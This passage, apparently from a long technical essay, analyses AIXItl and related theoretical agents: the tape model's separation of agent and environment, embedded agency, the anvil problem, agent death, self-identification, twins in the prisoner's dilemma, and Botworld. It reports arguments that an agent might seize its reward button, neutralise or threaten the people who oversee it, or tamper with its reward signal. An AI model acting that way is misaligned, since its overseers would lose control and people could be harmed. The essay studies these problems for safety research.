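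Cutter could have prevented this by remembering its claim of 9, which nothing in the new percept contradicted. VA(p) doesn't require that. A stricter condition would also require a program to back up each claim with its later ones:

    claim in cycle k ≤ expected reward in cycle k + the program's own expected claim in cycle k+1

If every candidate met this condition, AIXItl would be a valid approximation too. The argument works backward from the last cycle, where no replacement is possible and the selected program's expected reward is at least its claim. After the second-to-last cycle, AIXItl may switch programs, but only to one whose claim is at least as high as the current program's. The same argument then applies to each earlier cycle. But the condition would exclude some programs that act well, and AIXItl would need a proof that each candidate meets it.

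Very high limits should make the problem smaller. Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's "in some sense" as t, l and l_P grow. AIXItl's actions can't always settle on AIXI's, because running AIXItl with higher and higher limits would then compute AIXI in the limit, and Leike and Hutter proved that no program can do this. A weaker kind of convergence does hold for a finite lifetime, which allows only finitely many histories. With high enough limits, some candidate can claim a value close to the best attainable after each of these histories. The program that AIXItl follows must then have a true value close to the best as well, so each action loses very little value, whichever program AIXItl follows next. The theorem doesn't indicate how high the limits would have to be.

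### Is UCAI more powerful?

Katayama's UCAI plans as AIXI does, using environment programs of any length written in languages where every program finishes. Typed lambda calculi, which are formal systems for defining and applying functions, are one family of such languages.

UCAI therefore has to add up infinitely many environment programs. It can compute the total to any desired precision because the weights shrink quickly and the rewards are bounded, so very long programs can't affect the leading digits. Since every program finishes, UCAI can calculate those digits in finite time, and they never change afterwards. Katayama's first theorem proves this for the value of each action.

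Choosing an action is harder, because a program that compares two exactly equal values digit by digit will never finish. Katayama deals with this by reducing each environment program's weight by a random fraction, which he suggests capping at 2^-64. Accidental ties then have probability zero. He proves in his second theorem that UCAI's choice of action is computable with probability 1, given an ideal source of random bits.

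Neither theorem limits how long UCAI takes per cycle. It has to work through the tree of possible futures, and it may need many digits to tell two nearly equal values apart. If there is a deadline, UCAI can compare values using the digits it has so far and choose at random among the actions still tied. Katayama thinks it would remain more powerful than AIXItl even then, because it can skip the longer environment programs once the shorter ones have determined the choice. This is plausible for some histories, but he offers no theorem for it and says the time saved is unpredictable.

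UCAI covers a wider range of environments than the bounded-mixture agent, because a typed lambda calculus can simulate any Turing machine with a timeout. But it covers a narrower range than ξ, the standard for the version of AIXItl that Hutter adopted, because it leaves out environment programs that sometimes fail to finish. Katayama considers this omission harmless, because the real world can imitate a Turing machine without completing the machine's whole computation within one cycle.

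The theorems about UCAI and AIXItl don't show which would act better. UCAI finds the best action under its own mixture, however long that takes, while AIXItl has a time limit and may follow a program whose claimed value is provable but low. Katayama doesn't compare UCAI with AIXItl, and Theorem 14 doesn't cover UCAI, which has no time limit. A version of UCAI that stopped after t steps in each cycle, made a provable claim about its value and fitted into l bits would be one more candidate for AIXItl to run.

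## Why the output channel does not reach the program

Hutter ranks a candidate program by the reward it would earn if it chose every action up to the horizon. This ranking makes sense only if the program stays the same until then. In his formal model it always does, because neither its actions nor the environment can modify it.

### Two machines and two shared tapes

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines, p and q. A Turing machine consists of a fixed table of rules, tapes that hold symbols, and heads that read and write them. p and q each have an input tape, an output tape and a work tape for calculations.

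The agent and the environment are machines that share only two tapes. The agent writes its actions on its output tape, which the environment reads as input, and the environment writes percepts on its own output tape, which the agent reads as input. Hutter describes their work tapes as "mutually inaccessible".

Both work tapes start empty. In each cycle, the environment q can read the action only after the agent p has written it, and p can read the percept only after q has written it, so neither machine can look ahead. AIXItl's outer loop, candidate programs, their saved results and their claims are all on the agent's side, and only the winning action is sent to the environment.

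### What the separation rules out

In this model, each machine's output depends only on what it has read from the other:

    q(a_1 … a_k) = e_1 … e_k
    p(e_1 … e_{k-1}) = a_1 … a_k

The first line means that the environment can't respond to the agent's code. Suppose two chess programs always make the same moves, but one calculates them and the other looks them up in an enormous table. No environment can treat these programs differently, for example by rewarding the shorter one more or penalising the one that uses more electricity. The environment also returns the same percept whether AIXItl takes a second or 40 trillion years to choose a given action.

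The second line means that the environment can influence the agent only through percepts. Suppose q simulates a building that contains a computer, and the agent's actions are keystrokes on that computer. The agent types a command that deletes a file containing an exact copy of its own code. q reads the keystrokes and erases some symbols from its own work tape. In the next cycle, p reads a message that the file is gone and works out its next action by the same rules as before. A simulated fire that destroyed the building would not change p either.

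The agent's actions can change as percepts come in, but the mapping from histories to actions is fixed before cycle 1. On a real computer, an engineer could connect the output to the memory that holds the program, but the tape model would no longer describe that machine.

### Why a policy has a value

Because nothing interferes with p or q, the pair produces exactly one sequence of actions and percepts. Hutter defines the value of p in q as the sum of the rewards in that sequence from cycle k to the horizon. Two programs with the same policy have the same value because q responds only to actions.

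Suppose a technician could replace p with another program after cycle 2. The rewards from cycle 3 on would result from the new program's choices, though we could still count them as consequences of starting with p. But the technician might read p's code to decide whether to replace it. Two programs with the same policy could then earn different rewards, so a policy would no longer have a single value.

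AIXItl's proofs also depend on the separation. A proof of VA(p) concerns the reward p would earn if nothing ever replaced or interrupted it, so it applies to machines in the tape model but not necessarily to a physical computer that might stop running p halfway.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes another difficulty for an agent that is part of its environment. The usual way to choose an action is to treat the environment as a function, try each action as an input and compare the results. But when the agent is inside the environment, the action it will take is a fact about that environment. An agent that knows this fact gives every other action a probability of zero, and calculating what to expect after such an action means dividing by zero. This problem doesn't arise with separate tapes, because q accepts any action as input, including those that p will never take.

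### The player outside the game

Cartesian dualism is René Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate but act on each other. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy. They mention the common comparison of AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him.

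Demski and Garrabrant describe a game player, Alexei, who can hold in his head every game he might be playing and never has to think about the brain he is using to play. Emmy, by contrast, is "playing real life". She is smaller than her environment and made of the same sort of parts, so she can improve or damage herself. She has no clearly defined input and output channels. AIXI is a good model of Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant know of no comparable theory for Emmy.

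They add that AIXI is made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its environments, which are computable while AIXI is not. But AIXItl is computable, so a large enough universe could contain a computer that runs it. AIXItl is dualistic only because its definition places it outside its environment, on the other side of the tapes.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) likewise separates limits on an agent's computing power from side channels, which are ways for the environment to affect the agent other than through percepts. Wyeth writes that a video game won't reach out of the console and "perform brain surgery on you". If it could, thinking faster would not protect the player.

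### Writing, reading and representing

An agent can be cut off from its program by being unable to write to it, read it, or represent it as a part of the world that determines the agent's actions. In the tape model, AIXItl is cut off in all three ways, but a physical agent doesn't have to be.

Rob Bensinger's dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* includes an agent that can read its program without representing it in this way. Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI, proposes a scanner that sweeps over AIXItl's transistors and reports their states as percepts. Rob B, who presents Yudkowsky's arguments and some of Bensinger's own, replies that the agent would learn to predict the scanner's readings but would still plan as if nothing could corrupt its memories or the way it chooses actions.

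Rob B also argues that AIXItl is too large to appear among its own hypotheses. This objection applies only to the bounded-mixture agent, because Hutter's AIXItl doesn't limit the size of environment programs.

Wyeth gives an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of an agent whose actions can change its program without its knowledge. A robot is cleaning up the site of a nuclear disaster, where the radiation in some rooms is strong enough to flip bits in its memory and make it misbehave. An AIXI-like robot plans its later actions instead of predicting them, so it would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

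By contrast, a person who knows that their decisions depend on their brain has good reason to wear a helmet, even if they can't read a single neuron. An agent trying to avoid damage benefits more from representing its program as something the world can change than from being able to read it. This leaves open whether AIXItl could learn a substitute for such a representation.

### Preferences about inputs and no drive to improve

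Bensinger lists three symptoms of AIXI's dualism: it cares only about its inputs, it has no drive to improve itself, and it treats itself as immortal.

AIXI's goal depends only on its inputs because its formula adds up rewards, and rewards are part of the percepts. According to Rob B, an AIXI that understood its situation well enough would seize the reward button and neutralise anyone who might stop it. Hutter also expects that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, but he regards this as a problem with any intelligence superior to humans. If there were no people to manipulate and the rewards served the agent's survival, AIXI might tamper with its reward signal directly. Hutter thinks it would probably avoid doing so, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

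His argument works only if tampering would reduce the agent's later rewards. If tampering guaranteed the maximum reward in every cycle up to the horizon, AIXI's formula would give the agent no reason to avoid it.

This symptom doesn't follow from the tape model. A player can care about what happens in the game as well as the score, and a commenter on the dialogue notes that Alex Mennen has described a version of AIXI with goals about the environment.

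The lack of a drive to improve has more to do with dualism. AIXI has no use for improvement, since its formula assumes that every later action will be the best one. AIXItl could benefit from an upgrade, but its candidates can't take the benefit into account. Suppose the agent could buy hardware that would let it raise t tenfold. The extra reward that better programs would earn afterwards can't count towards a candidate's claim, because V(p, h) covers only what p itself would earn. AIXItl would buy the hardware only if some candidate predicted that the purchase would bring more reward for another reason, such as a trainer rewarding it.

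Rob B similarly argues that if people train AIXItl by rewarding it for upgrading itself, it will learn which upgrades they reward, and these may not be the ones that would help it most. He concludes that even the best dualistic agents would not go through an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of self-improvements.

A dualistic agent could still build other machines. A second robot is part of the environment, so an environment program can represent how well the robot works and how much reward its work will bring. Rob B remarks that if AIXI built computable agents to act in its environment, it would soon learn not to make them dualists. So AIXItl might design a better agent and leave the work to it, without treating the new agent as an improved version of itself.

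### The anvil

The best-known illustration of the immortality symptom comes from a comment Yudkowsky wrote in March 2008. *Anvil Problem*, an Alignment Forum entry, quotes him predicting that both AIXI and AIXItl would eventually drop an anvil on their own heads "just to see what happens", because they can't conceive of an outside event that would change how they compute.

Neither agent is curious for its own sake, so either one would need to expect some reward from the experiment. In Rob B's example, an agent at the top of a cliff may suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom. If the worst it has experienced is a brief punishment, jumping may look like a reasonable way to find out.

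Rob B thinks that what the agent would expect to perceive after the anvil landed depends on its experience. An agent that had always lived in a laboratory would probably expect to keep seeing it. If the agent had noticed that grit on the camera lens spoiled the picture, it might even expect a clearer view once the camera was gone. This makes self-destruction a real possibility, but it doesn't prove Yudkowsky's claim that the agent will eventually destroy itself.

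Xia's solution is training. A person could reduce the reward a little whenever the agent starts to lift an anvil, and the agent would learn to avoid anvils without having to understand death. Rob B has several objections:

- The agent would learn what its trainers consider dangerous, so it might ignore a threat that they would overlook.
- Small punishments might not outweigh the hope of a large reward. To be safe, the agent would have to expect a punishment about as large as all the reward it could still earn.
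- The agent might notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button. It could then go to the edge of the cliff when no one was there and find that nothing happened.

### Damaged robots and flat batteries

Hutter's 2007 paper briefly discusses robots that can break. A robot that starts to malfunction does its task less well and receives less reward, so it will try to maintain itself to maximise its reward. This argument works in the tape model because a worn wheel is an object in the environment and a low reward is an ordinary percept.

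The problem is damage that comes without warning. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty, then stop and receive no further reward. Hutter calls this death and says it leaves too little time to learn. He concludes that a robot in the real world can't start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive. Animals have reflexes, innate behaviour, internal rewards linked to the state of their organs, and a protected childhood, which lasts for years in humans. Lower animals rely more on reflexes and innate behaviour.

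Learning from gradual damage works well for wheels and arms but is less reliable when the damage affects the agent's computation. Xia suggests harmless experiments, such as sticking a magnet on one of the agent's fuses and letting it see that its right arm slows down. Rob B replies that an agent won't learn much from tampering with its memory if it then forgets that it did so. Such forgetting can't happen in the tape model, because p always has the complete history.

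### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, point out that AIXI's mixture already contains something like death. Some environment programs produce percepts for a while and then stop, for example because they get stuck in an endless loop. If such a program fits the history, the probabilities of all the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing part as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die:

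    L(h, a_k) = 1 − sum of ξ(e_k | h, a_k) over all percepts e_k

"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines an agent's death in cycle k as the percept e_k never arriving. A policy needs a new percept before it can choose another action, so the interaction ends there.

Suppose only two environment programs fit the history. One has weight 1/32 and always returns a percept. The other has weight 1/64 and stops if the agent drops the anvil. If the agent drops it, one third of their combined weight leads to no percept, so L is 1/3.

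Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises expected reward, this kind of death is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 forever. Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on whether its other rewards are above or below 0. Suppose a safe action would bring ten more rewards of 0.5. That action is worth 5 and the fatal action is worth 0, so the agent stays alive. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the safe action is worth −5. The fatal action is still worth 0 because there are no rewards to subtract from, so the agent now prefers to die. In most of reinforcement learning, such a shift would not change the agent's choices.

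Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain immediate death, as long as another action has some value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, so that an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, but acknowledge that a suicidal agent would itself be a risk.

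AIXItl's rewards are never negative, so no outcome is worse for it than death. An environment program that stops adds nothing to V(p, h) for later cycles. If a candidate's plan would stop most of the environment programs that fit the history, the candidate can therefore satisfy VA(p) only by claiming a low value.

The claim that AIXI and AIXItl can't take death into account at all is therefore too strong. Rob B's better objection is that they will consider death too unlikely. He argues that a program that fits the history and then halts needs an extra instruction, so a shorter program that carries on will outweigh it. Xia replies with the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, whose expected continuation is 2 and then endless zeros. Rob B accepts this example but doubts that endless zeros would follow as clearly from the complicated history of an agent at the edge of a cliff.

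The equivalence that Martin and colleagues proved strengthens Xia's reply. Since endless zero rewards are worth the same as death, the agent only has to predict that its rewards will stop, not that its percepts will. An environment program might simulate the laboratory and take the percepts from a simulated camera and reward cable. If the anvil crushed both, this program would naturally produce zeros from then on, and it would need extra code to keep showing the laboratory. Rob B's argument doesn't exclude this, but no theorem guarantees that such programs will have most of the weight.

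Experience can also make an agent overconfident, because it can learn from surviving but not from dying. Suppose it gives equal credence to two environments that are identical except that one is safe and the other has a 10% chance of killing it in each cycle. After the agent survives 20 cycles, its credence in the dangerous environment falls to 11%, even if that is the true one. Martin and colleagues prove that survival never raises the agent's credence in the dangerous environment relative to the safe one. In the long run, AIXI's estimate of its risk of dying from the actions it actually takes goes to zero, whatever the true risk is.

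The estimate need not fall for actions that AIXI avoids. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions, a safe one and a fatal jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence that the cliff is harmless and continues to treat jumping as possibly fatal. This caution comes from the initial weights of the environment programs, not from anything AIXI has learned about cliffs.

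In all these results, death means that q stops writing percepts. The agent's program is undamaged and waits for a percept that never comes. If an anvil destroyed only part of a real computer, percepts might keep arriving while a damaged program chose the actions, in which case no probability would be missing. An environment program can imitate some effects of this damage by ignoring the agent's actions or replacing them with others, as a broken arm would. But V(p, h) would still be calculated as if an undamaged p were choosing every action up to the horizon.

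## What AIXItl could learn about its own program

Suppose AIXItl runs on a computer in a laboratory, with a camera for percepts and a robot arm for actions. The camera shows the arm, some cables and the computer itself, and a printout of Hutter's nine steps lies on the desk. As Rob B points out, the computer is a physical object that its surroundings can affect, so the tape model is false here. Could the agent work out that the computer on the desk is choosing its actions?

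Three abilities are involved:

- **Representation:** do the agent's hypotheses include worlds with a machine that runs its code?
- **Prediction:** can the agent work out what that machine will do?
- **Identification:** can the agent treat the machine's output as its own choice?

AIXI cannot represent the machine that runs it. AIXItl can represent that machine but can predict it only roughly. Neither can identify the machine as itself, because of the form every environment program takes.

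### The proof that no AIXI is computable

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, so they include a world containing a working AIXI only if some program can compute AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that no program can. Given a program that supposedly computes AIXI, they construct a world in which it fails.

Suppose that a program π computes AIXI's policy. An environment program μ can then run π on the history in every cycle and compare the result with what the agent actually does:

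    r_k = 0   if every action so far is the one π would have taken
    r_k = 1   if any action so far differs

Leike and Hutter call μ the adversarial environment. An agent that acts as AIXI does gets nothing there, while an agent that departs from AIXI's policy once gets 1 in that cycle and every later one. Since μ is a program, it has some weight in the universal mixture, say one billionth. If we measure value as an average of future rewards, so that it lies between 0 and 1, the contradiction takes four steps:

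1. AIXI acts in μ. It always does what π does, so it receives 0 in every cycle.
2. The mixture's predictions converge to the truth for the actions the agent takes. AIXI therefore comes to expect almost no reward, and in some cycle its expectation falls below one billionth.
3. In that cycle AIXI could take a different action, which would earn 1 forever if μ is the true environment. μ has predicted every percept correctly, so its share of the belief is still at least one billionth. The different action is therefore worth at least one billionth.
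4. AIXI always takes the action with the highest value, so its expectation can't be below one billionth. This contradicts step 2.

So π doesn't exist, and no environment program can run AIXI, although one could contain a lookup table for a single finite lifetime. Such a program would have almost no weight because it would have to store an entry for every possible history.

### Copies of AIXItl in the mixture

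AIXItl is a program, so μ can run AIXItl in place of π. This time there is no contradiction, because the argument fails at step 4: AIXItl doesn't always take the action with the highest value. In this world AIXItl never earns any reward, because the simulated copy makes every move that AIXItl makes. No amount of experience helps, although almost any other program would eventually depart from AIXItl's actions and collect 1 in every cycle after that.

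Most worlds with a copy in them are less hostile. Some environment programs simulate a laboratory with a computer that runs AIXItl. The copy adds little to the length of such a program because AIXItl's code is so short. A program's weight in the universal mixture depends on its length, not its running time, so the copy's enormous setup time does not reduce the program's weight.

The bounded-mixture agent is worse off, because it takes far longer than t to choose a single action. A program that simulated the agent step by step would therefore exceed the agent's time limit for environment programs, however short the program was. A faster program might happen to produce the same actions. For example, if the agent has pressed left in every cycle so far, a very short program that always presses left describes its behaviour perfectly. But that program models only a habit, and it would fail as soon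 as the agent had a reason to press right.

### Predicting a machine that is too slow to run

Suppose the true environment is a laboratory containing a copy of AIXItl. To predict what happens next, a candidate program may need to know what the copy will do. The copy takes about 2^l · t steps per cycle, but the candidate has only t. With the settings from the earlier example of AIXItl's computing requirements, the copy takes 10^39 steps and the candidate has 10^9.

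Saving results from one cycle to the next doesn't help. A candidate that did nothing but simulate the copy would need some 10^298 cycles for the copy's setup, then about 10^30 more to reproduce a single one of the copy's cycles.

If the copy has the same history as AIXItl, it takes the action that the winning candidate proposes, so the winner's proposal correctly predicts the copy's action. But the winner has no quick way to establish that it will win. Theorem 14 would let it show only that the copy's highest claim is at least as high as its own. To show that no other candidate claims more, it would have to examine the other candidates, and there are up to 2^l of them.

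A proof could sometimes replace the calculation. For instance, a candidate might prove from the nine steps that the copy never looks for new proofs after its setup, or that the copy's choice depends only on its history. General facts like these help predict how the copy responds to a changed wire or a missing file, but they are rarely enough to tell whether it will press left or right.

Approximating the copy is more promising. Suppose the candidate has watched the copy press buttons for 1,000 cycles and found a simple rule that gets 990 of the presses right. An environment program can replace the copy with this rule and a list of the ten exceptions. Specifying which ten cycles were exceptions takes about 78 bits, whereas a list of all the presses would take 1,000. The program then reproduces the history exactly and runs quickly, so the candidate can count its weight.

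But if the rule's accuracy stays the same, the list of exceptions grows by about 78 bits every 1,000 cycles, and the program's weight shrinks each time. A program with an exact copy in it never needs a list, so in the long run it will outweigh this approximation in ξ by an enormous factor. However, a candidate can't count a program's weight towards its claim until it has shown that the program fits the history. Here that means showing that the copy would have made all those presses. So the hypothesis with more weight may be one that no candidate can use.

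*How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning*, a LessWrong post, describes a game in which something short is similarly hard to find. In each round, the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses 0 or 1. It then sees a 256-bit string s that SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, turns into h. Pressing 1 earns a dollar. A person would ignore the strings and press 1.

The strings matter to AIXItl's candidates because an environment program has to print them to fit the history. A program that contains s can compute h from it and needs about 256 bits for the round. One that stores h directly needs 512 bits, so it has only about 2^-256 times the weight. Before the button press, however, nobody knows a practical way to get from h to s. A candidate that happened to have the right s in its own code could count the heavier programs and make a vastly higher claim, whichever button it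 pressed. Another candidate that also contained s and pressed 1 could claim slightly more, so AIXItl may still do well in the game. A claim therefore measures both how well a candidate acts and how much of ξ it can account for.

Likewise, a candidate with an unusually good account of the copy's past might win the vote even if another candidate had a better plan.

### The action as a free input

Even a perfect prediction of the copy would not solve the problem of identifying it as AIXItl's own program. Leike and Hutter define an environment as a function that takes a sequence of actions and returns probabilities for the percepts, which they note is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. An environment program therefore predicts what follows an action, but not which action the agent will take.

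Call the computer on the desk M. M runs AIXItl, so AIXItl's action in each cycle is, as a matter of physical fact, M's output. An environment program may simulate M down to the last transistor and work out that its output will be "left". The program still receives a_k separately and has to be ready for "right". What should happen to the robot arm then? Different programs can answer this differently:

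| Environment program | If a_k matches M's output | If a_k differs from M's output |
|---|---|---|
| Action moves the arm | Arm moves as M directs | Arm moves as a_k directs |
| M moves the arm | Arm moves as M directs | Arm moves as M directs |
| Stops on a mismatch | Arm moves as M directs | No further percepts |

All three programs print the same percepts as long as the action matches M's output, which it always does because M produces the action. Experience therefore can't change the programs' relative weights, which depend only on their lengths.

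"M moves the arm" may well be the shortest program. Like the others, it has to specify which wires in the simulated laboratory carry the percepts, but it doesn't need to specify where to insert a_k. It is also the closest to the physical truth. But it can't help AIXItl choose an action, because if a_k has no effect, every action has the same value. Suppose 99% of the weight belonged to "M moves the arm" and 1% to "Action moves the arm". The 99% would add the same amount to the true value of every candidate that fits the history from now on, so the 1% would decide which candidate was best, and AIXItl would plan just as it would with no information about M.

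Under "stops on a mismatch", the agent continues only if it does what M does. It would treat a mismatch as death, with no reward afterwards, so it would have a reason to imitate M. This resembles identification more closely, but imitating M is different from recognising that M's output is whatever the agent decides. People don't deliberate by predicting what their brains will do and then matching the prediction.

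AIXItl can still learn about its body. In front of a mirror, it would find that a shape in the glass moves when it sends a command to the arm. It could also learn that cutting a certain cable stops the arm from responding. Both are facts about how its percepts depend on its actions. But as with the scanner in Bensinger's dialogue, it lacks the hypothesis that a change in M's memory would change how it chooses.

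### The LessWrong dispute

Commenters on LessWrong argued about this in 2014, and some changed their views considerably during the discussion. One first asked whether the critics meant that no environment program can describe the agent as part of the world, or that such programs exist but never gain enough weight. The commenter doubted both claims, reasoning that some programs simulate a robot that behaves almost exactly as AIXI would. Such a robot really is in the laboratory, so weight should concentrate on these programs as evidence comes in. The commenter also argued that people can learn that they have brains, and if Solomonoff's method couldn't learn the same fact from the same evidence, human learning would have to be something no program can do.

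Alex Mennen replied that the problem is closer to there being no suitable program. AIXI considers every computable model of the environment's inner workings, but it uses one fixed model of itself and of how it interacts with the environment. In every world it considers, the agent is separate from the environment.

Another commenter objected that some of those worlds come close to self-modification. In these worlds, the environment responds to the agent's actions until a certain moment, then ignores them, and a "successor" inside the environment controls whatever the agent used to control. An agent that gave such a world enough weight would want to leave a good successor behind. On this view, the only open question is whether the agent would give these worlds enough weight. The commenter saw an obstacle to this, because an agent that experiments on its own code may do irreversible damage before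 it has learned anything. The commenter proposed built-in instincts or a period of protection, as Hutter did for robots.

Mennen accepted that AIXI considers such worlds but thought it "overly generous" to call this identifying itself with the successor. He also gave three reasons to doubt that they would help:

- The successor has to be computable. AIXI isn't, so the successor can never be AIXI.
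- An approximation of AIXI has to become more and more accurate to keep up with a growing history, and so it gets longer and loses weight.
- Before the agent has modified itself, it has no observations of what happens afterwards. A hypothesis that will predict those observations correctly is of no use to it yet.

The first commenter gave up part of the original position after tracing a simulated robot through one cycle. The simulated physics determines the signal that enters the robot's computer, but AIXI's planning formula determines the signal that leaves it. So the causal chain inside the simulation breaks at the computer, however detailed the physics is. The commenter later wondered if the simulation could continue through the computer without a break and discard every action that didn't match the robot's output, which would be the third program in the table.

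Two of Mennen's three reasons are much weaker for AIXItl. A program can contain AIXItl exactly, so the successor can be an exact copy, which doesn't get longer as the history grows. But the time limits create a similar problem for the candidates, which can't verify the exact copy and have to use approximations.

His third reason applies fully to AIXItl. Suppose that in one program the action always moves the arm, while in another it does so only until somebody rewrites M's memory, after which M's output moves the arm. Both programs fit the history equally well until the first rewrite, so no experience before then changes the odds between them. If the condition about the rewrite takes 20 extra bits, those odds are about a million to one against the second program.

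The best counterargument is that experience can change which programs are left. Suppose the agent has watched technicians reprogram a hundred other robots, and each then behaved differently. Any program that fits this history must already include a rule about memory and behaviour. Applying that rule to M might then take only two or three extra bits, and exempting M might take even more. Roughly the same process leads people who have never had a serious head injury to believe that one would affect their thinking. So "nothing makes it likely in advance" is too strong for an agent that has seen many examples. But even then, the agent would be learning that a machine on the desk will take over from it. It would still evaluate its present action, and all the actions before the takeover, as free inputs.

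### Two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky argued in 2003, on a mailing list about artificial general intelligence, that it matters whether an agent identifies itself with a machine, even if it predicts its percepts correctly. He was looking for a fair and physically possible test, scored only by reward, that people could pass by reasoning and AIXItl could not. Shane Legg, another AI researcher, guessed that he meant a quiz on statements like the one in Gödel's theorem. Yudkowsky replied that AIXItl would do well in such a quiz because it would learn whatever procedure the examiner used to mark the answers. The weakness he had in mind appears in games like the prisoner's dilemma.

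Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. One player's rewards are:

| Other player's move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

Suppose both players are AIXItls with the same settings and the same history, and they play once, in their last cycle. AIXItl is deterministic, so they will make the same move. Only two outcomes are possible, and both players prefer the one where both cooperate.

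AIXItl compares the moves differently. Assume for now that only one environment program fits the history, that it simulates the twin, and that its weight is 1. The program receives AIXItl's move, a_k, as a separate input, so the twin's move doesn't depend on it. Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the twin does, so a candidate that defects always has a higher true value than one that cooperates.

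No candidate has time to simulate the twin, so a candidate that cooperates can safely claim only 0, while one that defects can safely claim 1, the least that defecting can earn. AIXItl therefore defects, the twin does the same, and each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

A claim of 3 from a candidate that defects, based on a proof that the twin will cooperate, would be false if it won. AIXItl would defect, and so would the twin, because it would be following the same candidate. If a candidate that cooperates won with a claim of 2, both players would cooperate and the claim would be correct. Nothing in Hutter's definitions forbids that outcome. But the candidate would have to prove in advance that its claim is never too high. That proof would have to rule out a higher claim by any candidate that defects, so it would amount to a prediction of AIXItl's own choice.

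In a May 2003 message, *Re: Status of Superrationality*, Yudkowsky proposed instead that an agent should decide as if it controlled the "Platonic output" of the mathematical object that represents its decision system, and so the output of every machine that runs that system. He mentions a simpler version by Wei Dai, in which the agent evaluates the state of the multiverse given that its choice is A, and again given that its choice is B. Either rule leads the twins to cooperate. AIXItl can't follow either rule, because its environment programs contain no fact of the form "my choice is A" that anything else in the world could depend on.

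AIXItl could cooperate for the wrong reason. It receives the twin's move as part of the percept, which comes after its own action a_k, so an environment program can read a_k and output a copy of it as the twin's move. This "mirror program" has the wrong mechanism, since the twin never sees a_k, but its predictions are always right. Under this program, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. If mirror programs have more than half of the weight and programs with a separate twin have the rest, cooperating has the higher value.

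In a single game with no relevant past, nothing favours the mirror program over equally short programs in which the other player always defects or always cooperates. If the twins have already played 20 rounds, and their moves always matched but followed no simple pattern, the mirror program fits that history. A program that stores the twin's moves as a list also fits, but it needs about 20 more bits, so the odds favour the mirror program by roughly a million to one. An exact simulation of the twin fits too, but it is longer because it has to include AIXItl's code, while the mirror program only copies its input. The mirror program also runs quickly, so a candidate can count that program's weight and claim a high value for cooperating.

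An AIXItl with this history would probably cooperate with its twin. If someone replaced the twin with a program that always defects, AIXItl would cooperate with that program too and receive 0. If both twins had defected in all 20 rounds, the history would fit a program in which the other player always defects, and AIXItl might never try cooperating.

The twins also come up in Bensinger's dialogue. Rob B thinks such an agent is missing from its own hypotheses, and concludes that two physically identical ones "could never fully understand each other". Abe Dillon objects in a comment that no agent could meet this standard perfectly. He has a point about prediction, because a program that tried to run itself in full before every decision would never reach the decision. People can't simulate their own brains either.

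But the twins can cooperate without simulating each other. Each needs only to accept that both run the same program on the same history, and to treat the other's move as a consequence of its own decision. Dillon's objection doesn't apply to this step, and AIXItl can't take it however much time it has.

Programs designed differently from AIXItl can partly replace simulating each other with proving facts about each other. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study programs that can read each other's source code before playing a single game. They use provability logic, which deals with what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to construct programs that cooperate with each other. These programs choose their moves based directly on proofs about the opponent's move. In AIXItl, a proof that the twin will cooperate would only supply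 a number for V(p, h), which is 2 for a candidate that cooperates and 3 for one that defects.

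## A game that an embodied AIXItl cannot win

A player that can read another's source code can respond to that code as well as to the other's moves. In 2014 Nate Soares, then a new researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a game in which one player inspects the other's program and trades only if it finds a binding commitment there. A very short program wins this game. Soares argued that an embodied AIXItl, one that runs on a machine inside its own environment, never wins, however large it is and however long it trains.

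Soares had no doubt that a physical AIXItl would be extraordinarily powerful. He was arguing against the idea that AI research amounts to building better approximations of AIXI.

### Robots on a grid

The game takes place in Botworld, a simulated world that Soares wrote with his colleague Benja Fallenstein. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released it in April 2014 as a technical report that is also a working program. According to *Exploring Botworld*, Botworld is meant to provide simple, concrete cases that existing theories of agents handle badly, such as an agent whose source code others can read.

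Botworld is a grid of cells, each of which is either a wall or a square that can hold robots and items. Some items are worth money, some are shields, and some are parts for building more robots. When the game ends, each player's score is the total value of everything carried by the robots in that player's home square.

Every robot contains a register machine, a simple computer whose memory is a row of numbered registers. Register 0 holds the program, register 1 the input and register 2 the output. The source code, which Soares (2014) published as *Illiterate Botworld*, repeats four operations in every step of the game:

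1. Read a command from each robot's register 2, then empty that register.
2. Carry out all the commands.
3. Write a description of what happened in the square into register 1.
4. Run the program in register 0 for a fixed number of instructions. The program should leave the robot's next command in register 2.

The seven commands are move, lift, drop, inspect, destroy, build and pass. None of them rewrites the registers of the robot that issues it, but a program's instructions can write to any register, including register 0. Any program that runs for long has to write to register 0, because the machine uses up the instructions there as it executes them. To repeat a loop, a program must copy the loop back into register 0.

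Botworld partly separates a robot's computation from its surroundings, since the register machines are basic objects that can't wear down or overheat. But a robot can read all of another robot's registers by inspecting it, and wipe them by destroying it. In Hutter's tape model, the environment can't read or erase the agent's memory.

### The Precommitment game

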